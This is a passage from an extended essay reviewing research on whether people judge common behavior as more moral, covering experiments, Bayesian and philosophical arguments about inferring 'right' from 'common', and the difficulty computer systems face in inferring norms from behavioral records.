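Learning how common a behavior was changed participants' views of what others approve of a good deal, but hardly changed their views of what is right. Learning that a behavior was common had no detectable effect on their own moral judgments, and the estimate is precise enough to rule out even a small average effect. Learning that it was rare made them slightly more critical, so in all five studies the group who heard "80%" was more lenient than the group who heard "20%", by 1 to 6 points out of 100. When judging whether most people would approve, the groups differed by 24 to 30 points.

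These figures cover only behaviors that people see as negative. That may be why "80%" changed beliefs about approval so much more than "20%" did, since people probably assumed from the start that few others would cheat or steal and that most would disapprove. Participants who had already thought a behavior common raised their ratings of approval less when they heard "80%" and were more likely to lower them when they heard "20%". People who treat commonness as evidence should respond this way, because they learn little from being told what they already think.

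Commonness had the least influence on participants' own judgments of harmful acts. Their judgments of conventions and of unfair acts such as cheating became more lenient after "80%" and stricter after "20%". Their judgments of harmful acts, such as stealing, mocking someone to their face or spreading a nasty rumor, became slightly stricter after either figure, as did their judgments of personal preferences. Since both figures had the same effect, some of this change may have come from rating the same act twice. Yet participants expected commonness to affect other people's judgments of harmful acts as much as it affected other people's judgments of unfair acts.

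Deutchman and colleagues find it paradoxical that people seem to think others' moral judgments are easily swayed, when most people's are not. But participants could have had a better reason for their answers. If you learn that 16 out of 20 students cheated, you can reasonably conclude that many of those 16 don't think cheating is very bad, without supposing that the figure changed anyone's mind. The figure is evidence about those students' opinions in a way that it isn't about your own.

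The results probably differ from those of the sharing game partly because people began with firmer opinions. Most adults decided long ago what they think of stealing a colleague's lunch, but few have a settled view on how much of $20 a stranger should put into a pot. Asking for the same rating twice may also have discouraged participants from changing it. But that would have reduced all the effects, and the ratings of what others approve of still changed considerably.

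### Ten people once or one person ten times

If people are least influenced where their opinions are firmest, commonness should most affect judgments of neutral acts. Endress and Ahmed (2022), in *Generic learning mechanisms can drive social inferences*, found some evidence of this. In their study, 144 people read about Noah, a traveler who spends ten days in each of several imaginary cities. In Qrita, he sees a woman wearing sunglasses at the bus stop every day. In one version it is the same woman each time, and in the other it is ten different women. Noah sees the behavior ten times in both versions, and only the number of people differs. The researchers call this number type frequency, a term from linguistics for the number of different words that follow a pattern, such as adding "-ed" for the past tense.

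Each participant read 24 such stories, a third about good acts, a third about neutral ones and a third about bad ones. When ten people had done something instead of one, the share of answers in which participants said that others in the city were likely to do it rose from 45% to 71%. The share in which they said that people there would find it morally acceptable rose from 62% to 72%. The participants' own acceptance rose only from 61% to 64%. As in the studies by Deutchman and colleagues, the information affected what people believed about others much more than it affected their own judgments.

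The small rise in participants' own acceptance was statistically reliable only for neutral acts. Endress and Ahmed suggest that a neutral act can acquire moral value just because several people do it. But in this experiment the effect was not reliably larger for neutral acts than for good and bad ones, although it had been in a pilot with 90 people. Participants also already accepted good acts 96% of the time, which left little room for an increase.

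Endress and Ahmed explain why the number of people should matter with a model of an ideal observer. The observer assumes that people are consistent, so a woman who wears sunglasses on Monday will probably wear them on Tuesday. Seeing her again adds nothing new. Seeing another woman in sunglasses does, because it makes it less likely that the first was an exception. Each new person multiplies the odds that the behavior is typical of the city by

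1 / ((1 − ε)(β / α) + ε)

Here α is how likely the behavior is if it is typical of the city, β is how likely it is in people generally, and ε is the proportion of people who are exceptions. If β is half of α and ε is 0.1, this factor is 1 / 0.55, or about 1.8. Seeing the behavior in ten different women multiplies the odds by nearly 400, while seeing it ten times in the same woman multiplies them by only 1.8.

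The experiment also helps distinguish commonness from repeated exposure, which is how often a person has come across an act. You might read fifty reports about one politician's bribe and get used to the story without believing that bribery is widespread. Noah saw the behavior ten times in both versions, so exposure can't explain why participants judged them differently. For the same reason, the experiment couldn't detect any separate effect that exposure might have.

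*Even arbitrary norms influence moral decision-making* (2018) reports that people followed norms in their moral decisions even when they understood that the norms were arbitrary and did not reflect what other people preferred. The result held after the researchers controlled for mere exposure. It is close to the lottery case and hard for the inference account to explain, since that account predicts that people will ignore a norm they know is arbitrary. But the experiments measured what people chose to do, not whether they thought it right, and a person can follow an arbitrary custom just to fit in. The lottery experiment would still be needed to test whether arbitrary norms also affect moral judgments.

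### When a good act seems better for being rare

Law, Wu and Capozzoli found that participants judged disapproved acts less harshly when they were common, showing the common-is-moral effect, but judged approved acts more moral when they were rare. They ran five studies and a supplementary one, with 2,562 people from nationally representative samples in the United States. The pattern held for everyday behaviors, invented ones and ones that participants suggested themselves, and also when the researchers varied the norms surrounding a single act. The researchers explain this pattern with Contextual Normative Morality Theory, in which the effect of an act's commonness on moral judgment depends on how approved the act is, and vice versa.

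The same combination predicted how harmful and how cooperative participants thought an act was. So some people may judge common bad acts less harshly because they think each one does less damage. For example, one more person taking a shortcut across a lawn does little harm once there is a path.

A small student project found a similar pattern in a sharing game. In *Moral Reference Frames*, Dawson tried to replicate the findings of Lindström and colleagues with 107 undergraduates, using the rules from the example of four players with $20 each. Over five rounds, Player A always kept the money and Player B always gave. The other two players gave most of their money in one version and very little in the other. Participants rated both A and B about 0.4 points less moral on a nine-point scale when the other two players were generous.

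Participants also rated how moral giving and keeping are in general. Both seemed less moral when the other players were generous, which Dawson presents as contrary to Lindström and colleagues. Only the result for giving conflicts with theirs, because giving was common in that version. Keeping was rare, so its lower rating agrees with their findings. Both differences were about 0.6 of a point and could easily be chance.

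Deutchman and colleagues included good acts in two of their studies and then dropped them because the initial ratings were too high to rise much. For most of these acts, ratings rose slightly after participants heard "80%" and fell after "20%". For others, especially acts of fairness, ratings fell after either figure.

| Study | Bad or selfish acts, when common | Good or generous acts, when common |
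|---|---|---|
| Lindström and colleagues | More moral | More moral |
| Law and colleagues | Less bad | Less moral |
| Dawson | Slightly more moral, perhaps by chance | Slightly less moral, perhaps by chance |
| Deutchman and colleagues | More approved of by others, with almost no change in own judgment | Mostly small rises, but mixed |
| Endress and Ahmed, own judgments | No reliable change | No reliable change |

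None of these studies found that bad acts seem clearly worse when they are common. Their results differ for good acts, which may be due to the question asked, the study design or the acts themselves.

When people rate how moral a good act is, they could be rating whether people should do it or how much credit people deserve for doing it. Participants in research by Anderson and colleagues inferred that praised acts were rare. The researchers also asked 150 people to name one act that is a duty and one that goes beyond duty. Participants rated the acts beyond duty as deserving more praise (5.5 out of 7, against 3.8) but also as things people have less reason to do (5.3, against 6.4). The two ratings were almost unrelated. So if a good act becomes common, people could see it as more of an obligation and less of an achievement, and their rating of how moral it is could rise or fall.

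This can't be the whole explanation, because participants in the sharing game also thought generous choices more deserving of a penalty when they were rare. Someone who saw rare generosity as a special achievement would be unlikely to want to penalize it. Perhaps some participants disliked generous players for making the others look bad, or took an unusual choice as a sign that the player was ignoring the group's expectations.

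Whether people already know what others approve of probably matters more. A participant who watches strangers play an unfamiliar game has to infer from their behavior what they expect of one another, so when most players give, giving may look like the rule. But when people judge an act that they know everyone approves of, its commonness adds little to what they know about approval. Commonness still affects how a person who does the act compares with everyone else, so returning a lost wallet seems less remarkable in a town where everyone returns them.

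People can therefore draw two conclusions from how common an act is, one about what others accept and one about how the person compares with them. If many people cheat, cheating is probably more widely tolerated and the cheat is no worse than the rest, so both conclusions favor leniency. The conclusions conflict when the act is good. If many people give, giving is probably expected, but the giver is no better than the rest. This would explain why the studies mostly agree about bad acts and disagree about good ones. It also fits Dawson's design, in which participants rated named players side by side and so had reason to compare them.

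The results could also depend on which acts are studied. Keeping quiet in a library takes so little effort that hardly anyone would earn special credit for it, even if it were rare. Giving a kidney to a stranger is such a large sacrifice that it would probably remain admirable even if many people did it. Lindström and colleagues studied a single kind of generosity, while Law and colleagues found their pattern across many kinds of behavior. The findings of Law and colleagues are therefore the better guide to acts that people already approve of, which means that "common is moral" is too simple as a general rule.

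A direct test would use one act, such as giving blood. Researchers would tell some participants that 10% of the adults in a town give blood and others that 90% do, then ask whether not giving is wrong and how much praise a donor deserves. If people draw both conclusions, those told 90% should be more likely to think that not giving is wrong, and should praise donors less. If participants also learned beforehand that the whole town approves of giving blood, the effect on wrongness should shrink and the effect on praise should remain.

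### The appropriate and the common in 90 societies

Outside the laboratory, people's ideas of what is common and what is appropriate are closely related. Eriksson, Strimling and colleagues (2025), in *Everyday norms have become more permissive over time and vary across cultures*, asked 25,422 people in 90 societies to rate how appropriate 15 behaviors were in 10 situations, such as kissing in a job interview or laughing in a library. Smaller groups rated how common these 150 combinations were. The correlation between the average ratings was 0.84, so differences in perceived commonness could account for about 70% of the differences in appropriateness.

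This doesn't show that people find behavior appropriate because it is common. Eriksson and colleagues point out that norms also influence behavior, and people presumably refrain from kissing in job interviews because they know it is inappropriate. Something else could also affect both ratings. In the same survey, people's main objection to reading a newspaper at the movies was that it makes no sense. Its pointlessness makes the behavior both rare and inappropriate, since hardly anyone would want to read in the dark, whether or not others approved, and someone who did would seem odd.

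The correlation also compares behaviors using averages over many people, so it can't show whether a person who thinks a behavior is more common also finds it more appropriate. *The common-is-moral association is stronger among less religious people* examines this using answers from more than 35,000 people in 31 European countries, who rated how frequent and how justified eight questionable behaviors were, including cheating on taxes and casual sex. People who thought a behavior was more frequent than other people did tended to think it more justified. Individuals also tended to rate the behaviors they thought were more frequent as more justified than the rest.

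But this doesn't settle the direction either. A person who cheats on taxes has a motive to believe that everybody does. Someone who sees nothing wrong with casual sex may have friends who agree, and may judge how common it is by what they do. The researchers had expected a stronger association among less religious people, who have less reason to follow religious authorities on moral questions and so may rely more on what others do. The finding supports this idea, though religious and nonreligious people differ in many other ways.

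Eriksson and colleagues found a similar difference between societies. They measured how much each society prioritizes individuals over the group, using dilemmas such as whether to cause someone pain or be disloyal to one's family. Societies that gave individuals more priority were more permissive in general but stricter about inconsiderate behavior and behavior that seemed senseless. The difference over senseless behavior almost vanished when the researchers adjusted for how common each behavior was. The researchers concluded that people in these societies object to senseless behavior because it is rare. This is plausible, but ratings of commonness may partly reflect how senseless people think a behavior is. Adjusting for commonness could then remove the difference even if rarity were not the reason.

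Changes over time could be better evidence about direction. For 12 of the behaviors, Eriksson and colleagues compared their ratings with those from a survey about twenty years earlier. Listening to headphones became more appropriate by about half a point on a six-point scale, as expected if people approve of what they see more often. But reading a newspaper also became more appropriate in 91% of the societies compared, although people presumably now read far fewer newspapers in public. Crying became more appropriate in every society, while flirting and arguing became less so in most. Changes in how often people cry, flirt and argue seem unlikely to explain all of this.

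### How norms change in whole populations

If people think common behavior is moral and act accordingly, common behavior should become even more common. Lindström and colleagues explored this by simulating populations whose members judge behavior by how common it is. Like real moral norms, the simulated norms were stable but sometimes changed suddenly.

For example, suppose villagers buy eggs from an unattended stall, and each thinks it is all right not to pay if more than half of the others don't. While 90% pay, the few who steal don't change anyone's mind. If a bad harvest leaves just over half the village unable to pay, the rest start to think that not paying is all right, and soon nobody pays. Even after a good harvest, people may not go back to paying, because not paying has become the norm.

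The simulations show that judging by commonness is enough to produce norms like these, but not that real norms work this way. Villagers who dislike being the only ones to pay would behave the same way without changing their moral views. The findings of Deutchman and colleagues are another reason for doubt. Learning that a bad behavior was common did not make participants' own moral judgments more lenient on average, and it made them only slightly more willing to do it. A norm against something people already consider clearly wrong is therefore unlikely to collapse this way, unless repeated small changes add up. Norms about new or morally neutral behavior are more likely to.

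*Common Actions Normalize Inequality in Third-party Morality* also includes simulations. The simulated populations were better off when individuals disliked unequal outcomes, and judging actions by how common they were helped keep cooperation stable. But when individuals also minded inequality less if it came from common actions, as the participants did, populations often ended up worse off because they came to accept unequal outcomes as normal.

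Judging by commonness can strengthen any norm, good or bad, so it can't explain why norms in different countries so often change in the same direction. Over the last half-century, acceptance of homosexuality rose quickly in both the United States and the United Kingdom, acceptance of sex before marriage rose more slowly, and acceptance of the death penalty fell. In *Global directions of change in moral norms*, Strimling, Eriksson and colleagues (2025) propose that arguments drive such changes. Their moral argument theory assumes that arguments about harm, fairness and liberty persuade nearly everyone, while arguments about loyalty, authority and purity persuade only some people, whom they call moral conservatives. An opinion has an argument advantage if arguments about harm, fairness and liberty support it better than they support the opposite opinion. Acceptance of gay marriage has one,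 because its supporters appeal to fairness and liberty while its opponents appeal mostly to purity and authority.

Suppose a population has 1,000 liberals and 1,000 conservatives, with each group evenly divided on an issue, and liberals find arguments for the favored opinion twice as convincing as arguments against it. In a given month, 10% of people hear an argument from someone chosen at random. Of the 500 liberals who reject the favored opinion, 50 hear an argument, and 25 of them hear one for it. If 40% of those 25 are convinced, ten change their minds. Another 25 liberals who hold the favored opinion hear an argument against it, and five of them change their minds. The favored opinion gains five liberals. Among conservatives, ten people switch in each direction. But the next month, slightly more liberals argue for the favored opinion, so conservatives hear more arguments for it and begin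 to shift toward it too.

Strimling and colleagues express this in two equations, which one can rearrange as follows:

change among liberals = ds[(p − l) + al(1 − p)]

change among conservatives = ds(p − c)

Here l and c are the shares of liberals and conservatives who hold the favored opinion, and p is the share of the whole population that does. The chance of hearing an argument is d, the chance that a convincing argument changes someone's mind is s, and the argument advantage is a. In the example, liberals change by 0.1 × 0.4 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.005, or five in a thousand.

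In this form, the equations also show that the theory is partly compatible with the common-is-moral effect. Both groups move toward p, the opinion's popularity in the whole population, and for conservatives this is the only influence. Among liberals, the argument advantage adds a push in one direction. The model therefore already includes a tendency to adopt common opinions, because people hear more arguments for them, but it doesn't include any influence from how common the behavior is.

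To test the theory, Strimling and colleagues collected survey data on 33 moral issues in 94 societies, some of it going back to the 1980s. They also asked people in Greece and the United States which arguments support each side of each issue. Opinion worldwide had shifted more toward positions that were better supported by arguments about harm, fairness and liberty. This relationship was stronger in societies that rely more on such arguments.

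This is good evidence that the content of a moral issue helps predict which way opinion will move. It is weaker evidence that arguments cause the movement, because the researchers asked about the arguments after most of the change had happened. By then, people may have heard the winning side's case so often that its appeals to fairness and liberty came to mind more easily. Strimling and colleagues assume that the balance of arguments stays the same over time, but acknowledge that nobody has tested this directly.

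Arguments and commonness could also affect moral judgment at different stages. When unmarried couples began living together in Stockholm in the mid-1800s, people considered it scandalous. One explanation for the practice is that weddings had become more expensive. If so, behavior changed before moral attitudes did, and for reasons unrelated to morality. The practice may then have seemed more acceptable as it became more common, while arguments about liberty made it harder to condemn. Because both influences favored acceptance, we can't tell from this history how much each contributed.

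Studying behavior that becomes more common despite good arguments against it would be more informative. Suppose tax cheating spreads in a country because the government stops checking. Arguments about fairness mostly count against cheating, so moral argument theory predicts that people will go on condemning it, perhaps more strongly. If people judge by commonness, they should become more tolerant of it. To see which belief changes first, researchers would need to repeatedly ask the same people how common and how wrong they think cheating is.

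## Whether moving from "common" to "right" is a mistake

Suppose people become more tolerant of tax cheating because they hear that many others cheat. A critic could object that "many people cheat" doesn't entail "cheating is all right", or that the number of cheats is poor evidence about whether it is. A critic might also object that this way of thinking gives people an excuse to put up with a bad situation. These objections need separate answers, because an inference can be weak without serving anyone's interests, or reasonable and still help to keep an unfair practice going.

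The objection about entailment is correct because, as Hume argued, facts about how people behave don't entail how they should behave. But it would matter more if people treated commonness as proof that a behavior is right, and they don't seem to. Deutchman and colleagues' participants hardly changed their moral judgments when they heard that a bad behavior was common.

### What other people may know

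Other people often know things you don't, and you can sometimes learn them from what they do. Suppose you are staying in a village and come to a gate marked "Private" on the way to the beach. You see that most of the villagers go through it. They may know that the farmer who owns the field doesn't mind.

Bayes' rule shows how much you should learn from this. Suppose that 80% of acceptable shortcuts become common, compared with 20% of unacceptable ones. Then

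new odds = old odds × (chance of being common if acceptable / chance of being common if unacceptable)

The fraction is 80/20, so learning that the shortcut is common multiplies the odds that it is acceptable by 4. If you had thought there was a 50% chance that the farmer didn't mind, the odds rise from 1:1 to 4:1, a probability of 80%. If you had started at 20%, you should now be at 50%.

Now suppose that the shortcut saves half an hour. Many people would take it even if the farmer did mind, so perhaps 60% of unacceptable shortcuts like this become common. The odds then rise by a factor of only 80/60, or 1.33. A probability of 50% becomes 57%, and one of 20% becomes 25%. If temptation made unacceptable shortcuts as likely to become common as acceptable ones, you would learn nothing about whether the shortcut was acceptable from the number of people who used the gate.

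You can learn more from a tempting act being rare than from its being common. With the same figures, 20% of acceptable shortcuts and 40% of unacceptable ones fail to become common, so learning that hardly anyone uses the gate halves the odds that using it is all right. If hardly anyone uses it, the villagers presumably have some reason to walk the long way round. Deutchman and colleagues' participants showed a similar pattern, becoming slightly stricter on average when they heard that a bad act was rare, though this may be a coincidence.

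These percentages are only for illustration. Nobody knows the true ones, and they must differ from one kind of act to another.

The visitor to the village already accepts the moral principle that you shouldn't cross people's land against their wishes, and lacks only a fact. The inference from "common" to "right" is harder to defend when everyone knows the facts and disagrees about the principle. Most people who accepted slavery knew that slaves were not free to leave. Their acceptance would have been evidence that slavery was right only if they were fairly reliable judges of right and wrong on that question, but many of them profited from slavery.

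According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, researchers think humans evolved a tendency to adopt whatever most people around them have adopted. This can help a newcomer learn which plants are poisonous or which norms a community has. But knowing a community's norms helps you get along there whether or not they are fair, so the tendency could have evolved even if it were a poor guide to what is right.

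### Practices that become right by being common

Conventions are a special case, because commonness can be part of what makes an act right. In September 1967, Sweden switched overnight from driving on the left to driving on the right. Anyone who kept left the next day would have endangered people, even though it had been the right thing to do the day before, only because the other drivers had changed sides.

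This argument doesn't cross Hume's gap between "is" and "ought", because it relies on the moral premise that you shouldn't needlessly endanger people. That premise was true before and after the switch. How other people drive determines how to comply with it.

Many practices that look less like conventions also work partly this way. Where restaurant owners pay low wages because they expect customers to tip, leaving nothing is unfair to the waiter. If nobody tipped and owners paid more, leaving nothing would be fine. So a common practice of tipping can make it right for you to tip, but it doesn't make tipping a good way to pay waiters.

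These two conclusions are easy to confuse. If everyone in a town expects mothers to collect their children from school at three, a mother who stays at work may leave her child waiting at the gate. The expectation gives her a good reason to go, but it may still be unfair. Whether fathers share the school run matters a great deal to mothers, whereas it makes no difference which side of the road a country drives on, as long as everyone uses the same side.

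### When many people are poor evidence

The eighteenth-century mathematician Condorcet showed how valuable agreement can be when people judge independently. If each of 101 villagers has a 60% chance of judging correctly whether the farmer minds people using the gate, the majority will be right about 98% of the time. But if the first villager decides and the other 100 copy, the majority will be right only 60% of the time, so seeing 101 people use the gate would be little better than seeing one. And if each villager is more likely to be wrong than right, perhaps because they would all like to use the shortcut, adding more independent villagers makes the majority even more likely to be wrong.

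When people are coerced, the number who do something can also be worthless as evidence that it is right. If a factory owner dismisses anyone who refuses to work on Sundays, nearly everyone will work on Sundays whether or not it is fair to ask them to. The two percentages in the Bayesian calculation are then almost the same, so the odds barely change.

People can also mislead one another without anyone pressuring them. In pluralistic ignorance, most people privately reject a practice but go along with it because they believe the others accept it. Each person's compliance then looks like approval to everyone else. Deborah Prentice and Dale Miller (1993), in *Pluralistic Ignorance and Alcohol Use on Campus*, found something close to this at Princeton. They asked 132 undergraduates to rate, on a scale from 1 to 11, how comfortable they were with students' drinking habits and how comfortable the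 average student was. The students rated their own comfort at 5.3 on average and the average student's at 7.0.

If the sample was typical of the university, the two figures can't both be right, since the average student can't be more comfortable than students are on average. Some participants may have played down how comfortable they were to seem responsible. But they probably also misjudged each other, because it is easier to see people at a party than to see their misgivings. In another of the studies, which followed students over a semester, men's attitudes moved toward the opinion they wrongly attributed to others, but women's did not.

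An average of 5.3 is only a little below the middle of the scale. It shows that these students were less comfortable with the drinking than they thought the others were, but it doesn't show that most of them rejected it. Even so, a newcomer who inferred from the parties that everyone approved of drinking would have been mistaken. An anonymous vote would have been better evidence, because it doesn't depend on what students think the others want to see.

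### The preference for what already exists

Some psychologists think that people favor existing arrangements even without evidence of this kind. Eidelman, Crandall and Pattershall (2009) use the term "existence bias" for the tendency to treat something's existence as a sign that it is good. *Why belief in species purpose prompts moral condemnation of individuals* (Lewry, Kelemen and Lombrozo, 2021) describes one of their experiments, in which participants considered whether a university should require 32 or 38 credit hours for a degree. Some were told that 32 was the existing requirement and 38 a proposed change, and others were told the opposite. Participants tended to judge whichever requirement they were told already existed as more "right", "good" and "the way things ought to be".

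A student who knows nothing else about credit hours could reasonably reach this judgment. The university presumably had a reason for choosing 32, and would probably have changed the number if it had caused serious trouble. On this informational account, participants treat existence as evidence, as they might treat the villagers' use of the gate. The preference would be a bias only if it were stronger than the evidence justified. An experimenter could remove the evidence by telling participants that the number came from a clerk's typing error the week before, then check whether the preference persisted.

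Blanchar, Eidelman and Allen (2024), in *Social change requires more justification than maintaining the status quo*, used the same scenario with 137 students and did not find the preference. On a nine-point scale from 32 hours to 38, the average was between 5.1 and 5.5 whichever requirement existed. The study was not designed as a replication, and with about 45 students in each group with an existing requirement, it could easily have missed a difference of half a point.

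The students did, however, demand more justification for a change. Asked whether strong reasons or a number of reasons would be needed to use a requirement, they averaged 6.36 out of 9 when it was a change and 5.34 when it was already in place. Another group read about a new degree program that had no requirement yet, at a university where some programs required 32 hours and others 38. These students averaged 5.56, close to the average for an existing requirement. So they did not demand extra reasons for a requirement that was new to the program, seemingly because other programs had already tried it, as the informational account would predict.

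In another of the studies, about an election, participants could choose questions that would bring out good or bad points about the incumbent or the challenger. Blanchar and colleagues combined these results with their other data on the same task, for a total of 285 people. Participants mostly asked about the challenger, and showed almost no tendency to seek good news about the incumbent and bad news about the challenger. The researchers think participants were looking for flaws in the alternative. But participants would also ask more about the challenger if they assumed they knew less about that candidate.

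The informational account explains their remaining study less well. Participants in that study favored keeping a city ordinance even when the evidence they read leaned toward changing it. If an ordinance's survival counts in its favor, it can outweigh some evidence against it, but it doesn't justify reading the new evidence as more favorable to the ordinance than it is.

*Change resistance moderates existence and longevity biases* (2016) reports two studies in which people who resist change seemed to favor common or long-standing things, while people who accept change rated such things lower. Both groups could be making inferences from different background beliefs. If you think old practices survive because they work, age counts in their favor, but if you think they survive because nobody has reviewed them, age may count against them. But the same pattern would appear if each group simply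 reached the conclusion it liked.

Kay, Gaucher and colleagues (2009), in *Inequality, discrimination, and the power of the status quo*, argue that people move from "common" to "right" partly because they like the conclusion. They think people want to see their society as fair and legitimate, a motive psychologists call system justification. In four studies, they strengthened this motive in some participants, for example by stressing how much those participants depended on their government. These participants were more inclined to think that existing arrangements, such as the large number of rich politicians (mentioned in Day and Fiske, 2017), should be as they were.

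Moving from "common" to "right" does not always lead people to favor inequality. *Women and (dis)interest in government* describes a related experiment in which 64 female students read that there were either many or few women in federal politics. The students with the strengthened motive who read that there were many expressed more egalitarian attitudes than the other groups. The result is tentative because each group had only about 16 students, but it fits the idea that people defend whatever they believe exists.

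The informational account can explain why the number of women in politics would affect opinions about whether women belong there, since a large number suggests that voters and parties think women do the job well. The account doesn't readily explain why strengthening a motive would change what people conclude from the same number, unless reminding people that they depend on the government also makes them trust it more.

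Experiments on "system threat" offer a clearer contrast, because they try to strengthen the motive to protect a comforting belief by having people read criticism of their country. If people are protecting such a belief, they should defend existing arrangements more, whereas on the informational account they should defend them less, because criticism is a reason to trust them less. *A Replication of System‐Threat Paradigm in Japan* (Kakimoto, Tsukamura and colleagues, 2026) tested this in two preregistered experiments based on an earlier paper by Kay and others, *Victim Derogation and Victim Enhancement as Alternate Routes to System Justification*. Neither found the predicted effects. Kakimoto (2025) had already found, in two other studies, that system threat made no difference to how people evaluated the poor.

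A replication of another study on system justification also found little support for the original result. In *Limited and Mixed Evidence for System-Sanctioned Change to Protect the Environment*, Kim, Stanley and colleagues (2024) tested 567 participants to see whether people who prefer the status quo would respond better to environmental protection if it were presented as preserving their way of life. The message did not detectably change the link between system justification and people's environmental intentions.

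None of these replications repeated the 2009 studies on seeing the way things are as the way they should be, and Japanese participants may respond differently from North Americans. But the replications weaken the general case that experimenters can change people's judgments by strengthening this motive. There is better evidence that people require more reasons for change, though much of it is also what we would expect if people treat survival as a sign of merit.

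### Haslanger on the normal, the natural and the good

Even a reasonable inference from common to right could help preserve an unjust practice. Sally Haslanger makes the most detailed case that talk of what is normal helps preserve such practices. In *The Normal, the Natural and the Good* (2014), she argues that people slide from the statistical use of "normal" to the normative one because they take two things for granted.

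Haslanger describes two assumptions that together turn a statistic into a rule. The Essentialist Assumption is that robust regularities are no accident, but come from the natures of things. The Normative Assumption is that things should express their natures, and that circumstances which prevent this are bad. Under these assumptions, if women do most of the childcare, it must be in their nature to do it, so they should do it, and a woman who prefers to compete in business is abnormal. These are the further premises that Hume asked for, but Haslanger rejects both, because many regularities result from how people have organized society, and what is natural is not always best.

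Speakers seldom state such assumptions. Haslanger argues that they belong to the common ground of a conversation, which is what everyone involved takes for granted. In one of her examples, someone asks the head of a department how a new colleague is doing, and he replies that she has never missed a class because of her baby. This suggests that mothers tend to be unreliable, and the suggestion stands unless someone objects, in which case the department head can say that he was only praising her attendance.

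Generic sentences such as "boys don't cry" can work in the same way. Haslanger imagines a coach shouting this at her injured son. She would answer that boys do cry, denying the regularity that the coach's demand seems to be based on. Leslie (2015), another philosopher, thinks the sentence can instead express an ideal for boys, which facts about how often boys cry would not challenge. Haslanger objects that this would leave her unable to contradict the coach. But she could contradict him by saying there is nothing wrong with a boy crying. That reply may even be better, because pointing out how many boys cry seems to concede that crying would be shameful if few did.

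Leslie recommends avoiding generics. Saul, in *Are Generics Especially Pernicious?*, replies that we don't yet have good reason to single out generics about social groups as especially destructive. This is more of a problem for Leslie's advice than for Haslanger, who also doubts that avoiding generics is the best solution. She points out that people treat the supposed rarity of homosexuality as evidence that it is unnatural and wrong, and one can draw that conclusion from a percentage as easily as from a generic. She would rather challenge the assumptions directly.

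Some evidence suggests that people make the Normative Assumption, or something like it. Lewry and colleagues told 94 adults about invented aliens, such as the Kulvaws, who "exist in order to dax". Participants rated Kulvaws who chose not to dax as less moral than aliens who declined to do something that was not their species' purpose (1.85 versus 2.05 on a scale from 0 to 4). But they also rated them as less warm and less able, so they may have formed a poorer impression of them overall. A second experiment, with 52 people, suggests a reason for the moral judgments. Participants inferred that what a species exists to do is good for the species, and they condemned members who failed to do it. So people may think that somebody benefits when things follow their nature, rather than that a nature deserves respect for its own sake.

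It is harder to show that such thinking keeps unjust practices going. Blanchar and Eidelman (2021), in *Implications Of Longevity Bias For Explaining, Evaluating, And Responding To Social Inequality*, found that people who more readily equate the long-standing with the good tend to see social inequality as more legitimate. Haslanger would expect this, but being content with inequality may also make tradition more appealing.

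The best reply to Haslanger is that moving from common to right doesn't favor injustice. If it makes people accept politics dominated by men, it should also make them accept politics with many women, as the experiment with 64 students suggests. Reformers rely on the same step when they point out how many people are gay. Haslanger says that people can't live together without a shared framework for making sense of what others do, and that a just society would need a better one. On this view, the mistake is a false belief about why a practice is common, and the remedy is to correct it.

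Haslanger's account of how practices sustain themselves shows why this is difficult. If people believe that women are naturally suited to childcare, employers design jobs for workers with someone at home, and mothers struggle in those jobs. Their struggles then seem to confirm that they belong at home. In terms of the Bayesian example, mothers would do most of the childcare under these conditions whether or not the arrangement suited them, so their doing it is hardly evidence that the arrangement suits them. A person could reason carefully from what they see and still reach the wrong conclusion. To learn whether the arrangement suits mothers, you would have to look at places where employers and schools don't assume that mothers will be at home.

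## What a record of behavior can and cannot show about norms

A visitor who is unsure about a gate marked "Private" can ask someone. A computer system that has to learn norms often has only a record of behavior, such as a month of camera footage or ten years of forum posts. The system can use this record to estimate how common an act is. To work out whether the act is permitted, it would also need to know why people do it, and very different reasons can produce the same count.

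### Two villages that swim equally often

Suppose that on a warm Sunday 62% of the adults in each of two villages swim in the local reservoir. In the first, nobody minds the swimming, but the water is cold and weedy. In the second, the water is pleasant, but people disapprove of swimming in it because it supplies their taps.

A simple model of choice shows how the two figures could match:

log-odds of swimming = benefit − cost of breaking a norm

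The odds are the chance that a person swims divided by the chance that they don't, and the log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds. In the first village, the benefit is 0.5 and there is no norm to break. In the second, the benefit is 2.5 and breaking the norm subtracts 2 from that. The log-odds are 0.5 in both villages, so the odds are e^0.5, or about 1.65, and the probability of swimming is 1.65 / 2.65, or 62%.

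Economists use this logistic form because people with the same options still choose differently. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, explain the usual interpretation that each person has reasons an observer can't see, such as a sore shoulder. In this model, an observer can infer only the difference in value between the options from people's choices. Filming the reservoir for a hundred summers would give you a more exact estimate of that difference, but you still wouldn't know whether the two values were 0.5 and 0 or 2.5 and 2. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) describes a similar ambiguity in sequences of choices and points out that it comes from the model itself, so a better estimation method won't remove it.

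An unpleasant duty could produce the same 62%. Suppose a third village expects everyone to swim that Sunday in memory of a drowned fisherman, and the water is freezing. The benefit of swimming is −1.5, but the penalty for staying out is 2, so the log-odds of swimming are again 0.5. Rare acts are just as ambiguous. Hardly anyone eats chalk or steals from a collection plate, but only the stealing is wrong.

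Frequency is still a useful guide in everyday life, where ratings of commonness and appropriateness correlate at 0.84. It fails where norms are most needed, when an act is tempting but wrong, or tedious but required. Choosing the simplest explanation doesn't help either. The simplest explanation of the 62% is that there is no norm, which is false in the second village. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2017) makes a related point about people who don't always choose what they want most.

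### What goes unrecorded

So far the camera has recorded every swimmer. Suppose instead that half of the swimmers in the second village wait until dark, so the camera counts only 31% of the adults as swimmers. A system that relied on the footage might infer that there was no norm and that people there didn't like swimming much, since a benefit of −0.8 with no norm would also give 31%.

Written records can err in the other direction, because people write about what is unusual. Suppose 990 of a shop's 1,000 customers pay and ten steal. If someone writes about one payment in a thousand and half of the thefts, the record will contain about one payment and five thefts. When unrecorded acts simply drop out like this, the model needs a third term:

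recorded log-odds = benefit − cost + log(chance of recording the act / chance of recording the alternative)

Here the third term is log(0.5 / 0.001), or about 6.2, which is more than enough to outweigh the true log-odds of theft, −4.6.

Records also tend to leave out what else people could have done. *Inverse planning of social interactions in relationships* (2026) notes that an action is informative only relative to the person's alternatives. If a canteen serves only soup, you can't learn much from seeing everyone eat it. Records can also omit the circumstances in which people acted. According to *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* (2026), a review of research on how people travel, a system without this information may mistake a traveler's beliefs or constraints for preferences. If the data don't show that an underpass floods, the system may infer that cyclists dislike the road leading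 to it.

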